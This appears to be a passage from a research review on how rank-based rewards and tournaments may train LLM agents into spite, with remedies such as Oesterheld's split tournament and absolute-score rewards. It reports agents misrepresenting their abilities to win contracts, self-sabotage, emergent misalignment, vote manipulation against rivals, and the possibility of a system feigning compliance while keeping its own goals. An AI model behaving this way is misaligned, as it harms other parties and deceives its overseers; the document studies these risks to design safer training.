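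Other population studies are harder to interpret. In one example from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, a population that began with eight aggressive players, two cooperative ones and some others had only aggressive players after 29 iterations. The aggressive players may simply have earned more, which would not be spite. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximizing agents built on the model Kimi-K2. The payoff maximizers took over in one of its games, as expected, because the paper's model of selection compares each type with the average of a very large population, which gives no advantage to spite.

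### Training on the difference in scores

Developers can also include the rival's score in the training reward. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 with three different rewards in a bargaining game. Two players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned from the dialogues that scored above average.

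| Reward | Weight λ | Score against itself, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points plus partner's | −1 | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 |
| Own points | 0 | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| Own points minus partner's | 1 | average always zero | not measured |

With the relative reward, the model became better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests, even the best versions routinely failed to reach agreements with people. A relative reward gives a player little reason to agree, since failing to agree leaves the difference in payoffs at zero, which is better for the player than any deal that gives the partner more. But few dialogues earned a positive reward, so the model may also have failed to learn the game, and the result doesn't show that it had become spiteful.

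The ranking step in this training, which kept the best dialogues, contributed almost nothing to spite. Each round compared 1,000 dialogues, two from each game. When the reward was a player's own points, taking a point from the partner lowered the average by only a thousandth of a point. The incentive to harm the partner came from subtracting the partner's points from the reward.

A two-player zero-sum game creates the same incentive, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on such games and found that their reasoning improved broadly, so developers have a good reason to use these games. But zero-sum play can't show whether a model has learned to gain points or to take them from others, because that difference is visible only in games where it can do one without the other.

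A contest can turn an ordinary game into a competition for rank. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest with 944 agents from 76 teams, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma for three players. Whoever had the highest total received +1 and everyone else received −1. If all three cooperated throughout, or all three betrayed one another throughout, they tied for first and each received +1. Players therefore gained nothing from the extra points that mutual cooperation earns, and a player who cooperated while another betrayed risked coming last.

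Some researchers deliberately train one agent to minimize another's reward to find the second agent's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in a cooperative game the first agent may ruin the game for both, which the paper calls self-sabotage. The second agent learns nothing useful from this. The paper proposes a training method that keeps the first agent from acting against its own interest in the game.

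Competition can also make agents harmful without making them spiteful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents bid for work in 50 scenarios and revised their own instructions as they went. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so, whereas a spiteful agent gives something up to harm a rival. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found more harmful behaviour in models trained to compete for an audience's approval.

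### Four routes to a spiteful preference

Macé and colleagues argued in 2023 that training might produce agents that value harm for its own sake. They worry about preferences more than behaviour because an agent will tend to protect its preferences, so a spiteful one could last. Such an agent would also be readier to fight, since destroying resources on both sides would cost it less by its own standards. They describe four ways in which this might happen:

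- Spite may work as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, and training then rewards the preference that makes the threat believable.
- Harm may lead directly to a high score, as when developers select the agent with the highest score in a shared environment.
- A model may learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it brings no benefit.
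- A model may generalize badly from training that had nothing to do with spite, or turn a slight tendency into a strong one.

Ranking agents against each other creates only the second of these, the reward for getting ahead. Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on absolute performance, which would remove that reward but not the reward for making others retreat. In the duopoly, owners who cared only about their own profit still chose a weight of one third on the rival's profit. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest leaving out games like Chicken, in which one player's aggression makes the other back down.

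They are not confident that any of this would work. They expect their proposals to matter most if developers fail to give an AI system the goals they intended, but it is unclear how much control developers would then have over its preferences. If early habits in training become lasting goals, developers would have to predict both the habits and the resulting goals. If only the final reward matters, the system would have to adopt that reward as its goal, rather than pursue another goal while pretending to comply.

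Removing spite might also backfire, because an AI system with good goals could get worse deals if others thought it less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because others may not be able to tell how spiteful a system is. But if others can't tell, one of the paper's four routes to spite is also weaker, because spite works as a commitment only if others can recognize it.

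Punishment remains a difficulty because we may want agents to punish cheating, and a justified punishment can look much like spite. Training may also fail to correct harsh punishments. If every agent cooperates because cheating would bring endless retaliation, the retaliation never happens, so training never penalizes it for being excessive.

### Does the behaviour become a preference?

Selection acts on what agents do, so it can favour a harmful habit as easily as a wish to harm. Qwen's behaviour in the last round fits a harmful habit. A spiteful preference should also appear in new situations, including ones where harming others brings no advantage.

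There is some evidence that training in one game can affect behaviour elsewhere. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a Qwen model to cooperate in one game, then placed 100 copies in a different simulation, where agents compete for resources and trade. Although all the agents had instructions to exploit others, 91.5 per cent of trades succeeded among the trained copies, compared with 21.6 per cent among untrained ones. The experiment did not test whether spite would carry over as well.

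Training a model to behave badly in one area can also make it behave badly in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that became harmful in many areas after training on insecure code or bad advice. Models also seem to have preferences that nobody trained into them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models choices between tasks and had them carry out the tasks they chose. The study found stable preferences, such as an aversion to tedium, many of which the training objectives do not explain. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

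These results make it plausible that training on relative scores could leave a general preference for harming others, but they concern other traits. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same games, rewarding one for its own score and the other for its lead over the other players. Each copy would then choose in private, with no ranking and no later rounds, between two outcomes: 5 points for itself and 5 for another agent, or 4 for itself and none for the other agent. If the copy trained on its lead chose the second option much more often, the training would have carried over. Experimenters would also need to vary what they told that copy, because it might still assume that someone was comparing scores.

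Ramamoorthy and colleagues partly addressed this question by having models choose from menus of points. The models chose once before learning who was ahead, again after learning their position, and a third time after seeing the other player's supposed choice. If a model gives up points to harm the other player in its first choice, that choice is harder to explain by the competition. But the models had already been through long and varied training, so their choices cannot show which part of it was responsible.

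### Splitting a tournament in two

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to remove the incentive for spite from tournaments. The organizer randomly divides the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays everyone in the other group and no one in its own, but is ranked only against its own group, so it never competes for a place with an entrant it can hurt.

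Suppose there are four entrants, W, X, Y and Z. Each player gets 10 points per match but can give up 1 point to reduce its opponent's score by 6. In the split tournament, W and X form one group and Y and Z the other.

| Entrant | Everyone plays everyone, no harm | Everyone plays everyone, W harms all | Split, no harm | Split, W harms both opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
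| X | 30 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| Z | 30 | 24 | 20 | 14 |

In the ordinary tournament, W loses 3 points and finishes alone in first place. In the split tournament, W falls behind X, the only entrant it has to beat, and gains nothing from the damage to Y and Z.

A larger tournament also weakens the incentive. With seven entrants, W would lose 6 points by harming all the others, as much as each of them would lose. But if only two entrants can realistically win, either could still gain by giving up 1 point to take 6 from the other. Oesterheld points out that a match between two such contenders is effectively zero-sum if they can recognize each other, however many others take part. He guesses that the problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, and larger in complex games.

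The split makes the results less reliable. With 40 entrants, each faces 20 opponents (the article says 19) instead of 39. If opponents vary independently, the random error in an entrant's average score grows by about 40 per cent. The lost reliability matters most in small tournaments, where spite also gives the largest advantage.

Outsiders can undo the design by merging the two rankings. In the example, W's 18 points would exceed the other three entrants' average of 16, so harming others would again improve W's standing relative to the field. If the organizer publishes the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a different winner. The organizer could publish only how far each entrant finished behind the best in its group, but a careful reader might still reconstruct the scores by finding near-identical strategies in both groups. Publishing only the ranks would hide more,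 but readers couldn't see whether the runner-up was almost as good as the winner.

The design also assumes that each entrant cares only about its own rank. Teams in the MINDGAMES contest submitted an average of about 12 agents each. A team with agents in both groups could sacrifice one agent to hurt another's rivals, so an organizer would need to keep each team's agents in the same group.

### Absolute scores and other remedies

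Paying entrants in proportion to their points would be simpler. An entrant that scored 100 would get $100, and W would lose $3 by harming the others. Oesterheld considers this the most principled scheme but an impractical one for a public contest. It would pay people just for entering, charging an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law, and organizers cannot award prestige in proportion to points.

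These objections are weak in training, where the reward is only a number. A developer can reinforce an agent's behaviour in proportion to its own score, or keep every agent that passes a fixed threshold. But if the developer keeps only the top few, the agents are again ranked against each other, even if each one's reward depended only on its own score.

Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. This reward may need only a small weight to cancel the effect of ranking. In the four-entrant tournament the weight needed is one third, the same as the weight on rivals' payoff in the first table. If the organizer adds to each entrant's score a third of what its opponents earned against it, W gets 31 after harming everyone and each of the others gets 33.7, so harm no longer puts W ahead.

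Developers could also test candidates against a fixed set of opponents and compare the candidates only with one another. The *MINDGAMES* contest has released such a set, made up of strong entries with few errors. This removes the incentive for spite only if the score counts points earned, because if it counts wins, as in the contest's prisoner's dilemma, hurting the opponent still helps. Fixed opponents also have a drawback in training, since *SPIRAL* found that models stopped benefiting when their opponents did not improve with them. Training two populations against each other, with selection only within each, might avoid both problems.

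When agents produce answers instead of points, the choice of judge matters. Ma and colleagues used an impartial judge and also tried letting the agents vote on one another's proposals, which reduced hostile behaviour in their debates too. The votes mostly followed the quality of the answers, but some agents marked rivals down to protect themselves, and the voting grew more competitive over the rounds. Oesterheld describes the same problem at scientific conferences, where reviewers may gain by scoring a competing paper low. Organizers use a remedy that resembles the split tournament and do not let people review the papers they are competing against.
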